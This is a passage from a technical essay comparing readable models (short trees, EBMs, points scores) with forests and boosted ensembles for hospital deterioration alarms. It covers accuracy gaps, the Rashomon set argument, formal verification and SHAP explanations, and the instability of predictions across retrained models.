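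That result also bears on Mohammad's study of December 2025, which found that ensembles helped on curved relationships but not on nearly straight ones. On the heart disease data, the three best ensembles beat logistic regression by 4.2 to 5.3 points, less than the 5 to 7 points reported in the paper's abstract. Mohammad did not try an EBM, which can follow curves, so part of the gap may come from using a linear model rather than an interpretable one. The *p*-values are probably too small, because they were calculated as if 25 scores from repeated splits of the same data were independent.

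The accuracy gap should be largest between a forest and a short tree, because averaging helps unstable models most. None of these benchmarks compares the two directly. Krishnamoorthy tested no single trees, Billa and colleagues tested no ensembles, and van der Linden and colleagues tested no forests. With some caution, though, van der Linden and colleagues' results can be combined with Breiman's older ones. Across 109 data sets, they found that a greedy tree with no depth limit was five times as large as an optimal tree at most five questions deep, but only marginally more accurate. If that held on Breiman's data, a forest's lead over a short optimal tree would be about the same as its lead over a greedy tree, which ranged from one point on diabetes to nine on printed letters. It could not hold for the letters, because a five-question tree has at most 32 leaves for 26 letters, but it is more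 plausible for a yes-or-no alarm.

A forest is also no longer the most accurate opaque model a hospital could choose. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, usually artificial, that then predict new cases from labelled examples without further training. *Tabra Blends* (Jia and Wang, 2026) reports that two of them led the TabArena leaderboard on 20 November 2026. TabArena uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten comparisons out of eleven, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000. Cheng and colleagues list tuned linear models at 949 to 988, which implies that they beat the default forest 43% to 48% of the time. Their own foundation model, in eleventh place, scores 1,676 and should beat the default forest about 98% of the time. Elo ratings ignore the margin of each win, so a model that is always better by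 a tenth of a point rates as highly as one that is always better by ten points.

### Where the lost accuracy goes

When the interpretable model does lose, the remedy depends on the source of the loss. The computer scientists Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy proposed in 2020 to treat interpretability as a restriction, under which the training program may choose only the readable members of some broader class of models. Let *R* be a model's error rate on new cases. Let *f*₀ be the best model in the broad class and *g*₀ the best readable one, and let *f* and *g* be the models that training actually produces. Then:

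*R*(*g*) − *R*(*f*) = [*R*(*g*₀) − *R*(*f*₀)] + [*R*(*g*) − *R*(*g*₀)] − [*R*(*f*) − *R*(*f*₀)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, the accuracy the interpretable model would still give up with unlimited data and perfect training. It cannot be negative, because every interpretable model also belongs to the broad class. The other two brackets measure how far each trained model falls short of the best in its class. A flexible learner overfits limited data more easily, so its shortfall is usually larger, and the difference can offset the approximation error.

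For example, suppose the best possible flexible model errs on 10% of cases and the best possible readable one on 12%. Trained on 500 patients, the flexible model might err on 15% and the readable one on 13%. The gap is then 2 + 1 − 5 = −2 points, so the readable model is more accurate. With 50,000 patients, the errors might fall to 11% and 12.2%. The gap is then 2 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.2 points, and the flexible model is more accurate. A hospital that measured the gap on a small data set should therefore measure it again as records accumulate.

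How much accuracy is lost depends on the form of the interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that additive models include all linear models, and linear models include all points scores. The best additive model can therefore never be worse than the best points score. Trees do not fit into this order. Suppose three warning lights are each on half the time, independently, and danger is present exactly when an odd number of them are on. Knowing the state of only one or two lights leaves the risk at 50%. Standard training of an EBM with pairwise terms would leave every curve flat and give every case the same risk. A tree that splits on all three lights makes no errors and needs only eight leaves.

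A greedy program would probably find that tree only by chance, however, because no first question makes the groups any purer. Imperfect search is therefore a third source of lost accuracy, and it is included in the readable model's shortfall under the formula. It can also affect EBM training. Krishnamoorthy points out that the program looks for pairwise terms only after fitting the single curves, so it may miss a pair of variables that are informative together but not separately.

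Van der Linden and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when trees are built by greedy search. With depth limits of three, four and five questions, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by an average of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. In simulations where the true rule was a tree three questions deep, greedy trees with that depth limit levelled off at 98% accuracy as the data grew, while optimal trees reached 100%. Exact search, which finds the optimal tree, is practical only for small trees. At a depth of four, it could handle 100,000 cases with about 250 yes-or-no variables in minutes. *Talking Trees* (2025) presents a newer way to search, in which the language model GPT-5 builds the tree step by step using the training and validation data.

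Designers can get a rough idea of what accounts for most of the lost accuracy by training both models on growing shares of the data. If the readable model's error has levelled off while the ensemble's keeps falling, more data will not close the gap, and the designers need a more flexible kind of readable model or a better variable. On a set of electricity-market records, for example, van der Linden and colleagues found that an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a greedy tree with over a hundred when both had 10,000 training cases, but the greedy tree, which had no size limit, kept improving with more cases. If the readable model's error is still falling, the designers need more cases. If an optimal tree beats a greedy one of the same size, they need a better training algorithm.

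### The Rashomon set argument

Some researchers doubt that the accuracy gap is usually large. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an analysis by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in 2019 and called it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim concerned structured data with meaningful variables, for which complex and simple models often perform about equally well after careful data preparation.

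Rudin, Lesia Semenova and colleagues later offered an explanation based on the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose error is within some tolerance of the lowest. They argued that noisy problems tend to have large Rashomon sets, and that a large set probably contains a simple model.

The effect of noise follows from a short calculation. Suppose chance reverses the outcome in a fraction η of cases, whatever the readings. A model that gets the underlying pattern wrong in a fraction *e* of cases then has an observed error of

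*e*(1 − η) + (1 − *e*)η = η + (1 − 2η)*e*

Noise therefore shrinks every difference between models by the factor 1 − 2η. A five-point difference becomes three points when η is 20% and one point when η is 40%, so more models fall within the tolerance. In a 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues described a second mechanism. Noise makes validation scores vary more, which pushes analysts towards simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models are good.

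A larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. If a fraction ρ of all models in a class are in the Rashomon set, and the class contains *m* simple models scattered at random, the chance that at least one simple model is in the set is about 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵐ. With ρ = 0.1% and *m* = 5,000, that is 99.3%. Simple models are not scattered at random, so Semenova and colleagues also give a version that instead assumes that every complex model has a simple one that makes similar predictions, and that the Rashomon set is wide enough to include such a simple model.

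The fraction ρ is hard to compute for most classes of model. Semenova and colleagues found in their experiments that different training methods tended to perform about equally well when the Rashomon set was large, so similar performance across methods is an easier sign to check for. The diabetes data show this sign, with logistic regression, a forest and boosted trees all within a point of one another.

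The argument doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for a particular data set. The data in the three-warning-light example have no noise, and no additive model with pairwise terms comes close to the best tree's accuracy. The argument gives designers a reason to search for a simple model, but they still have to find and test it.

The source of the noise also matters. If patients with identical readings really do have different outcomes, the shrunken gap is the true one, and a hospital loses little accuracy by choosing the simple model. But if clerks record the wrong outcome in 20% of cases, a five-point gap in accuracy on patients' real outcomes would show up as three points in the test results, and the hospital would underestimate what it was giving up.

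The tolerance can also hide a serious difference between models when dangerous cases are rare. At the New York study's rate of 3.4%, one percentage point of overall error could consist entirely of misses, which would be 29% of the dangerous cases. Two models can therefore be in the same Rashomon set by plain error rate and still perform very differently as alarms. The argument applies to a ward only if the designers define "close to the best" by detection at the intended false-alarm rate, or by an error measure that weights misses appropriately.

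Benchmarks can overstate or understate the accuracy gap. Using an untuned greedy tree as the interpretable model makes the gap look larger than it is, as Rudin and those who share her view usually complain, while using a weak ensemble makes it look smaller. The weak-ensemble problem partly explains why tuned linear models nearly tied with a default forest on TabArena, since only the linear models were tuned. A finding of no trade-off is therefore convincing only if the comparison includes a strong opaque model.

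Rudin's condition about meaningful variables excludes many problems. A nurse can sensibly give points for a fast pulse, but not for the voltage at one instant of a heart tracing. Someone first has to turn the tracing into variables such as rate and rhythm. The interpretable model can't use whatever those variables leave out, but an opaque model trained on the raw signal may be able to.

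## Explaining, checking and correcting an ensemble and a single model

A hospital that gives up some accuracy for a readable model expects that model to be easier to explain, check and correct. Ward staff want to know why an alarm sounded and what change would have cancelled it. The people who approve the alarm want proof that it will never classify certain patients as safe, and engineers need to repair it when a rule turns out to be wrong. These tasks are easy with a short tree and harder with a forest, though software can now do more of them for a forest than people often assume.

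### One alarm from a short tree

Suppose a ward alarm uses this tree:

- If the patient breathes more than 24 times a minute, the alarm sounds if oxygen saturation is below 92%. If saturation is 92% or higher, it sounds only if the pulse is above 110.
- If the patient breathes 24 times a minute or less, the alarm sounds only if systolic pressure is below 90.

One patient breathes 28 times a minute and has a saturation of 90%, a pulse of 120 and a systolic pressure of 115. The alarm sounds, and the path through the tree gives fast breathing with low oxygen as the reason. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how long it takes a computer to find explanations like this one. It defines a sufficient reason as a set of readings that guarantees the output whatever the other readings are. Fast breathing and low oxygen are a sufficient reason here,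 but so are fast breathing and a fast pulse, which the path does not mention. A nurse who read only the path might give oxygen and raise the saturation to 95%, without realizing that the fast breathing and pulse would keep the alarm sounding.

A contrastive reason is a set of readings that could reverse the output if they changed. Breathing rate alone is one for this patient, because at 20 breaths a minute the tree checks only the blood pressure, which is normal. Oxygen and pulse together are another. To find the smallest contrastive reason, a computer counts how many of the patient's readings would have to change to reach each leaf that gives no alarm. This tree has two such leaves, one requiring one change and the other requiring two.

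Checking a sufficient reason is just as quick. The computer fixes the chosen readings, follows every branch the other readings could lead to, and checks whether every leaf it reaches gives an alarm. It visits each leaf at most once, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long.

The same procedure can prove that a forbidden output never occurs. Suppose the hospital wants an alarm for every patient whose saturation is below 85%. A reviewer checks the leaves such a patient can reach and finds one with no alarm, reached by a patient with a saturation of 80%, 20 breaths a minute and normal blood pressure. An engineer repairs the tree by adding a question about saturation at that leaf. This can change the output only for patients who reach the leaf, so nobody has to recheck the rest of the tree.

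### The same work with 500 trees

Liu and colleagues counted 32,000 rules in a 500-tree ensemble. Each patient matches one rule in every tree, so a full explanation of a single alarm would list 500 rules of up to six conditions each. Many of the conditions would be nearly identical, such as a breathing rate above 22, above 23 and above 24.

Suppose 300 of the trees vote for the alarm. A change in the readings puts the alarm in the minority only if it turns at least 51 of those votes, plus one more for every tree that switches to the alarm. No single path through a tree shows which change would do that.

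Proving that an ensemble never gives a particular output is harder still. With 64 leaves in each of 500 trees, there are 64⁵⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf per tree, a number with more than 900 digits. Most combinations are impossible because their leaves have conflicting conditions, such as a pulse above 110 and a pulse below 100. The hard part is finding out whether any of the remaining combinations gives the forbidden output.

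Repairs to the forest are also less precise. Editing one leaf changes at most one of the 500 votes, so engineers usually have to retrain the forest and check all of it again. They could instead add a fixed rule that sounds the alarm whenever saturation is below 85%, whatever the forest's vote. This rule guarantees that one requirement but doesn't correct anything else the forest has learned.

### Why forests are hard in the worst case

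Bassan and colleagues show that checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest contrastive reason are fast for one tree but NP-hard for a forest. Fast means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so doubling the size might multiply the work by four or eight. For NP-hard problems, every known method can take exponentially long on the worst cases, so adding a single variable might double the work. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for these problems, though nobody has proved it.

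Their argument extends a construction used in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021). The construction starts with a list of *n* danger patterns, such as "fast breathing, low oxygen and no fever". Each pattern has its own tree, which votes for the alarm only when the patient matches that pattern. Another *n* − 1 dummy trees always vote for the alarm. A majority of the 2*n* − 1 trees is *n*, one more than the number of dummies, so the alarm sounds exactly when the patient matches at least one pattern.

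This forest sounds the alarm for every possible patient exactly when the list of patterns covers every possible combination of readings. Logicians have long known that checking this is intractable in the worst case. With 50 yes-or-no readings, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. A method that quickly explained every forest would also quickly solve this problem and thousands of others for which people have sought fast methods for decades without success.

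Making the trees smaller does not remove the difficulty. The covering problem stays hard even when every pattern has only three conditions, and a tree for such a pattern needs only three splits and four leaves. The difficulty comes from combining the votes, so a person could read every tree in the forest and still not know whether the alarm ever stays silent.

An ensemble with fewer trees is easier for a computer to analyse. The computer can go through every combination of one leaf per tree, discard the contradictory ones and count the votes in the rest. With *k* trees of *m* leaves each, there are *m*ᵏ combinations. Three trees with 64 leaves give 262,144, which a computer can check in seconds, and five give about a billion, but ten give about 10¹⁸. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. However, averaging fewer trees reduces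 variance less. If the trees' errors have a correlation of 0.05, an average of three trees has 37% of one tree's variance, compared with 5% for 500 trees. Deeper trees are also harder for a person to read.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable (NP-complete) even for a single tree, and it is harder still for a forest. This matters little for a short tree, because the path to the leaf is itself a sufficient reason and contains at most five readings if the tree is five questions deep. Most users would also accept a reason from which no reading can be removed, even if a smaller one exists. For a single tree, a computer can find such a reason quickly by trying to drop the readings one at a time.

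### Two linear models that vote

Averaging the scores of several linear models produces a single readable model. But if the models vote instead, Bassan and colleagues prove that explaining the ensemble is intractable even with only two models.

Suppose each yes-or-no reading has a positive whole-number weight, and let *W* be the total weight of the readings that are "yes" for a patient. The first model votes for the alarm when *W* is below some target *T*, and the second when *W* is above *T*. A tie counts as an alarm, so one vote is enough, and the alarm stays silent only when *W* equals *T*. This can happen if and only if some of the weights add up to *T*. With weights of 3, 5, 8 and 13, a target of 16 is reachable (3 + 13), so a patient with "yes" on only those two readings gets no alarm. A target of 10 is not reachable, so every patient gets one. For hundreds of weights with many digits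 each, determining whether *T* is reachable is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

If the designers average the same two models' scores instead, the problem disappears. The first model's score is *T* − ½ − *W* and the second's is *W* − *T* − ½, and a model votes for the alarm when its score is at least zero. One line of algebra shows that the average is −½ for every patient, so the averaged alarm never sounds. Any single linear model allows a similar shortcut. To find out whether some readings guarantee an alarm, a computer sets each of the other readings to the value that lowers the score most, then checks whether the total is still at least zero. This shortcut doesn't work for voting, because voting keeps only the sign of each member's score.

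The difficulty of analysing an ensemble depends on its models having large weights. Points scores have few possible totals, and a computer can list the reachable ones. Two points-based ward charts combined by voting would therefore be easy to analyse.

### What software can do with real forests

Worst-case results describe the hardest possible forests, and the forests that hospitals train may be much easier to explain. Izza and Marques-Silva translated forests into logical formulas and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. This method explained forests of realistic size, usually in a fraction of a second. In one of their small examples, three trees vote on whether a patient has heart disease. Two vote yes for a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain. Blocked arteries and chest pain together are a sufficient reason for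 the yes result, and clearing the arteries alone would reverse it.

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, computed every sufficient reason for each decision a random forest made, and all the shortest ways to reverse it. They tested forests of 9 to 100 trees, each at most four questions deep, on 19 data sets. Preparing a forest took between half a second and 53 minutes per class. After that, finding all the sufficient reasons for a decision took less than a second on most data sets.

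These explanations are exact, but they can be hard to use. In a forest of only 16 trees that classified radar signals, a decision had 761 sufficient reasons on average. All of them are correct, so someone has to decide which one to show a doctor. Ji and Darwiche also found that changing fewer than two variables, on average, was enough to reverse a decision. A doctor can act on that if the variable is oxygen saturation, but not if it is the patient's age.

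The New York ward forest was far larger than any of these. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that the time needed to verify that small input changes could not alter a prediction grew exponentially with model size. This time ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data set. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, although differences in the number and depth of the trees may partly explain this. A hospital that plans to rely on a solver should first try it on its own forest.

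### Checking safety rules on both kinds of model

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked the same safety rules on an ensemble and on readable models. The models predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a riverbank or similar drop. Kumar trained them on four variables from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and wrote down four rules that a sensible model should obey:

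- It never predicts sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep.
- Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- It never predicts sliding more than 2.5 kilometres from a drop when shaking is weak.
- It never predicts sliding under those same conditions on flat ground, which is a weaker version of the previous rule.

For each rule, a solver either found an input that broke it or proved that none existed. The ensemble had 100 boosted trees and was not a forest, but the same encoding would work for a forest because its average is also a sum of leaf values.

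| Model | Accuracy | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | 0 of 4 |
| EBM | 80.1% | 0 of 4 |
| EBM, risk must rise with shaking | 70.5% | 1 of 4 |
| Boosted trees, three variables constrained | 69.3% | 1 of 4 |
| EBM, all four variables constrained | 67.2% | 3 of 4 |

The readable model broke every rule that the ensemble broke. Its plotted curve for shaking had a dip that a reviewer could have caught by eye. The groundwater fault was harder to see because no single plot showed it. The groundwater curve correctly lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was deep, but closeness to a drop, slope and shaking could together outweigh that reduction. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to add up the right values from several plots.

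The EBM is easy to plot, but it was slower to verify than the boosted trees. The solver took less than a second to find a violation of each rule in the boosted trees, while one query on the EBM took 22 minutes. The EBM's pairwise terms are large tables, which became about 23,400 branching steps in the solver's formula, compared with 2,380 leaves in the whole boosted ensemble.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed some of these faults. Kumar ran the boosted trees on an evenly spaced grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation of the distance rule. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, in a strip 5 metres wide between the grid points. A fault that small may not affect any real site, but only four of the training sites fell in the region the rule covers, so ordinary test data would reveal little about the model's behaviour there.

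Kumar also found a shortcut for one of the rules. If no single tree's output ever falls as shaking increases, the sum cannot fall either. Checking the 100 constrained trees one by one took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for checking them all at once. The same shortcut works for a voting forest. It can show that the rule holds but not that it is broken, because other trees may outweigh one that fails the check.

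Correcting the models lowered accuracy much more than choosing the readable one did. The EBM was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the boosted trees, and the constraints meant to make it obey three rules lowered its accuracy by another 12.9 points. A model that called every site safe would have been 58% accurate. However, Kumar tested on a random fifth of the same sites, so the unconstrained models may owe some of their accuracy to local patterns that would not recur in another earthquake. Even the most constrained EBM broke the groundwater rule, predicting a 50.3% chance of sliding at one point just over the 5-metre limit. Its constraints fixed the direction of each variable's effect but did not limit their total.

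### What SHAP values leave out

Operators of forests often explain single alarms with SHAP values, which divide a patient's score among the variables. The method starts from the average score and reveals the patient's readings one at a time, recording how much each reading moves the expected score. The size of each step depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. For *n* variables, the value for variable *i* is

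φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other variables, |*S*| is the number of variables in it, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the readings in *S* are known.

Suppose the average risk is 10%. This patient's estimated risk is 30% if only the breathing rate is known, 20% if only the oxygen saturation is known, and 60% if both are known. Breathing rate adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 30. Oxygen saturation adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between this patient's risk and the average.

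Bassan and colleagues prove that computing exact SHAP values is intractable for a forest that classifies by vote. It is much easier if the forest averages its trees' numerical scores, because the forest's SHAP values are then the averages of the trees' SHAP values. Common methods for computing SHAP values also treat the variables as independent, so their calculations include combinations that rarely occur, such as very fast breathing with the oxygen level and pulse of a healthy person at rest.

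SHAP values show a doctor which readings pushed the score up or down, but not which set of readings would guarantee the alarm, what change would cancel it, or whether the output breaks a rule. In one of Kumar's examples, the model gives a 91% probability of sliding at a site where it should not predict sliding, because the groundwater is 5.65 metres deep. On the model's log-odds scale, the SHAP values are +1.67 for closeness to a drop, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater. An engineer would see three plausible reasons for the prediction and might well accept it, because groundwater, the variable that makes it unacceptable, ranks last.

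The SHAP values are correct in this example, since the fault is that groundwater has too little influence. An engineer who already had the 5-metre rule in mind could have noticed that −0.12 was suspiciously small. The fault with shaking also showed up when Kumar plotted the SHAP values for all the test sites together. A reviewer with time to study such plots can therefore learn more from SHAP than someone who sees the values for a single alarm.

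### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from research on pneumonia in the 1990s. American researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

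*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes medical records in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who were surviving because hospitals admitted them. The researchers could not tell what else the neural network might have learned, so they used logistic regression on patients instead.

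Caruana and colleagues then trained an additive model with pairwise terms, the same kind of model as an EBM, on pneumonia records. It again gave asthma a protective effect, but this time the effect was a separate term that doctors could see and delete or redraw. The readable model was no less accurate than a random forest, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.85.

A forest's operator could also have found this fault, by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in every patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. A computer could quickly run this test for all 89 variables in the New York study, and could manage the 3,916 pairs too. However, the result for a forest is an average, which may hide a different effect in, say, elderly patients with low blood pressure. In an additive model, the asthma term and its pairwise terms make up the variable's whole effect, so a reviewer can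 see all of it in the plots of those terms, though not every total that the terms can produce together.

The reviewer also needs medical knowledge. An engineer might have accepted the asthma term because it fitted the data. Test accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care.

### Experiments with people

A person handling one alarm has a few minutes and usually looks at one patient. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps in a situation like this. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight variables, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so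 any difference in their answers came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten ordinary apartments and then two strange ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported a quarter of a point more confidence in their model, on a five-point scale, than people who used the hidden eight-variable model. But they followed its predictions no more closely. Most people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

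The study used the strange apartments to test whether people noticed large errors. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model gave the most accurate estimates, and people who saw the model's weights gave the least accurate ones.

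A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results. In both, the eight-variable model with visible weights led to the worst estimates, which suggests that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth, with 800 people, visible weights again made people worse at correcting errors, but this effect essentially disappeared when a message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

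These experiments are only indirect evidence about hospitals. The participants were members of the public recruited online, the task was to estimate a number, and a wrong answer would hurt nobody. A nurse who uses the same chart every day may learn its weaknesses in a way that a participant who sees twelve apartments cannot. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people will catch a model's mistakes just because they can see how it works.

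The researchers themselves benefited from the visible weights. They saw the weight of $350,000 per bathroom, realised that the model would fail on a small apartment with many bathrooms, and invented one as a test case. Model reviewers do this kind of work. As in the pneumonia case, people with time and relevant knowledge examined the model as a whole and found a fault that they could then test or repair. Kumar's results limit this benefit to faults that show up in one term or a few, and a solver is more reliable for faults that come from many terms adding up.

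The experiments show a narrower benefit for people handling single alarms, who can predict what a simple model will do. This helps a nurse who has to calculate a score without a computer or wants to know how close a patient is to the threshold. The experiments do not show that readability improves decisions about individual cases. The two measures that removed the harm, asking for people's own judgement first and warning them about unusual cases, do not require a readable model, so a hospital could use both with a forest. It could also test on its own staff whether showing them the model's reasons adds any benefit.

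## What is lost by relying on one model

A reviewer can read every question in a short decision tree, but that tree is only one of many a hospital might have ended up with. Slightly different training records could have produced another tree that was just as accurate but used different questions and flagged different patients. Training an ensemble would show the hospital some of these alternatives, which it never sees if it trains and deploys only one model.

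### How one patient can change the whole tree

In the earlier Gini example, 50 of the 100 patients deteriorated. Splitting on a breathing rate above 24 picks out 30 patients, 25 of whom deteriorated, and gives an impurity of 0.4048. If splitting on oxygen saturation below 92% picked out 32 patients, 26 of whom deteriorated, the impurity would be 0.4081. The training program would choose the split with the lower impurity, so the tree would start with breathing rate.

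Deleting one record, of a patient who deteriorated while breathing fast with normal oxygen, changes the impurities to 0.4083 for breathing and 0.4036 for oxygen, so the tree now starts with oxygen. Everything below the first question can change too, because the program looks for the second question among differently grouped patients. Used alone as an alarm, each first question misclassifies 30 of the original 100 patients, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either tree at this stage. But a doctor would take the main warning sign to be fast breathing after reading the first tree and low oxygen after reading the second.

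Sometimes only the appearance of the tree changes. An alarm that requires both fast breathing and low oxygen can check either sign first and still sound for the same patients. But when a patient has neither sign, the explanation for the alarm's silence depends on which sign is checked first, and could be either slow breathing or normal oxygen. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call this predictive equivalence. They convert trees into a logical form that is the same for all equivalent trees, so that a reviewer can tell a real change from a reordering. The change in the 100-patient example is real, because the two questions pick out different patients.

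### How much readable models change when retrained

Guidotti and Ruggieri made an early comparison in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018). They trained several kinds of readable model 50 times on each of ten data sets, leaving out a different tenth of the cases each time, and checked whether the models kept using the same variables. Linear models were the most stable and decision trees were among the least stable. The ranking for predictive performance was roughly the reverse. However, the measure overstates the stability of some linear models, such as ridge regression, because they keep nearly every variable whatever the data, even if the weights change.

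*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests an additive model that can give each variable a small tree, at most two splits deep. Five refits, each on 80% of the rows, produced identical trees for 71% of 376 variables, and at least four of the five matched for 81%. Variables that got no tree in any of the five refits also counted as matches, so the figures may be lower for variables that did need a tree.

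In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) simulated the routine updating of car-insurance models and measured how far each variable's curve moved. On the data set they analysed most closely, the curves of linear models moved least, followed by those of explainable boosting machines (EBMs), and then those of additive models with smooth curves. Many of the EBM's least stable pairwise terms were present in only one of the two versions of the model. Individual curves moved most where data were sparse, such as for very old cars. Some of these movements cancelled each other out, so a model's explanation could change more than its predictions.

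### The same patient under 100 refits

Models with about the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions for some cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. If two alarms are each right for 90% of patients, they can disagree about as many as 20%, because each may be wrong about a different 10%. The choice of model can therefore determine which patients receive a wrong decision, and those patients have more at stake than a reviewer whose chart has been redrawn.

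Designers can look for such patients with a refit test. They draw 100 bootstrap resamples of the training data, repeat the whole training procedure on each, and apply all 100 models to the same patient. Suppose 55 refits raise an alarm and 45 do not. There are 100 × 99 ways to pick one refit and then another, and 2 × 55 × 45 of them give a conflicting pair. The chance that two random refits agree is therefore

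1 − (2 × 55 × 45)/(100 × 99) = 0.5

| Refits that raise an alarm, out of 100 | Chance that two refits agree |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 90 | 82% |
| 75 | 62% |
| 55 | 50% |

For the patient in the last row, the answer depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of which model the hospital deployed. The test does not show which answer is right, and even when all 100 refits agree on a patient, their answer may be wrong.

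In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, first on all 40,830 patients in the data and then on a random 500 of them, 35 of whom had died. The model trained on 500 patients gave one patient an estimated risk of 20%, but across refits that patient's estimate ranged from about 0% to 80%. With the full data, the range for a patient with an estimated risk of 20% was 15% to 25%.

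The usual accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem. The small model's AUROC was 0.82, slightly higher than the large model's 0.80, and 95% of its refits scored between 0.77 and 0.82. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients overall, so it can stay steady while the predicted risks for individual patients change a lot. The example also shows that a linear model's predictions for individuals can be unstable even if it always uses the same variables.

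### How often decisions flip

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained groups of neural networks on seven data sets, changing only the random starting values within each group. At least two networks in a group disagreed on 57% of test cases in a small set of German credit records and on 4% to 10% in the other six sets. When they instead removed a single training record, the figures were 26% and 3% to 6%.

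Explanations also varied between networks trained on the German credit data. For the same applicant, two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important variables. Unstable explanations are therefore not limited to trees. Averaging several networks made the explanations more consistent.

Black and colleagues then built selective ensembles, which can decline to answer. The members vote, and the ensemble abstains if fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven more than 5% of the time. An ensemble of five would always abstain, because five coin flips all land the same way with probability 2/32, or 6.25%. With ten members, at least nine must agree, and with 20, at least 15.

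In these experiments, no two selective ensembles of ten or more networks gave conflicting answers. Ten-member ensembles trained from different starting values abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and on 3% to 6% of cases in the other datasets. With 20 members, those rates fell to 17% and 1% to 4%, respectively. Ordinary ensembles, which always answer, still disagreed on some cases, though less often than single networks did. They were hardly more accurate than single networks, so the benefit of ensembling here was consistency.

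Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found much more disagreement when they resampled the whole training set. They trained 101 random forests on resamples of COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Two of the forests agreed less than 70% of the time for about half the people in the test data, and only about half the time for nearly a quarter. Each forest was already an ensemble, so using a forest does not by itself make decisions consistent. The amount of disagreement depends on the data, however. On Adult, a standard set of census records, agreement was above 90% for most people.

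Cooper and colleagues also tested a rule that withholds an answer unless at least 75% of pairs of refits agree. With 100 refits, at least 86 would have to give the same answer. On the Adult data, the forests' average error rate was 17% overall, but 8% for the people who still got an answer under this rule. For the rest, it would have been close to 40%. The same rule would leave almost half the COMPAS cases undecided. Combining forests into larger ensembles before checking agreement reduced abstentions, but the error rate on answered Adult cases rose to 14%.

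Flips can also mislead a hospital that checks whether its alarm is equally accurate for different groups. Cooper and colleagues found that single models trained on the same task could have very different error rates across groups, and that most of these differences shrank when they averaged over many models. A hospital that tests only one model might therefore blame the method for a gap that another resample would have removed, or miss a real one.

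### Sending disputed cases to a person

A ward could sound the alarm when nearly all ensemble members vote for it, stay silent when nearly all vote against, and ask a nurse to check the remaining cases. But if the ensemble abstained on 4% of 10,000 bed movements, staff would have 400 extra cases to review, more than the 340 dangerous cases expected at the New York study's rate.

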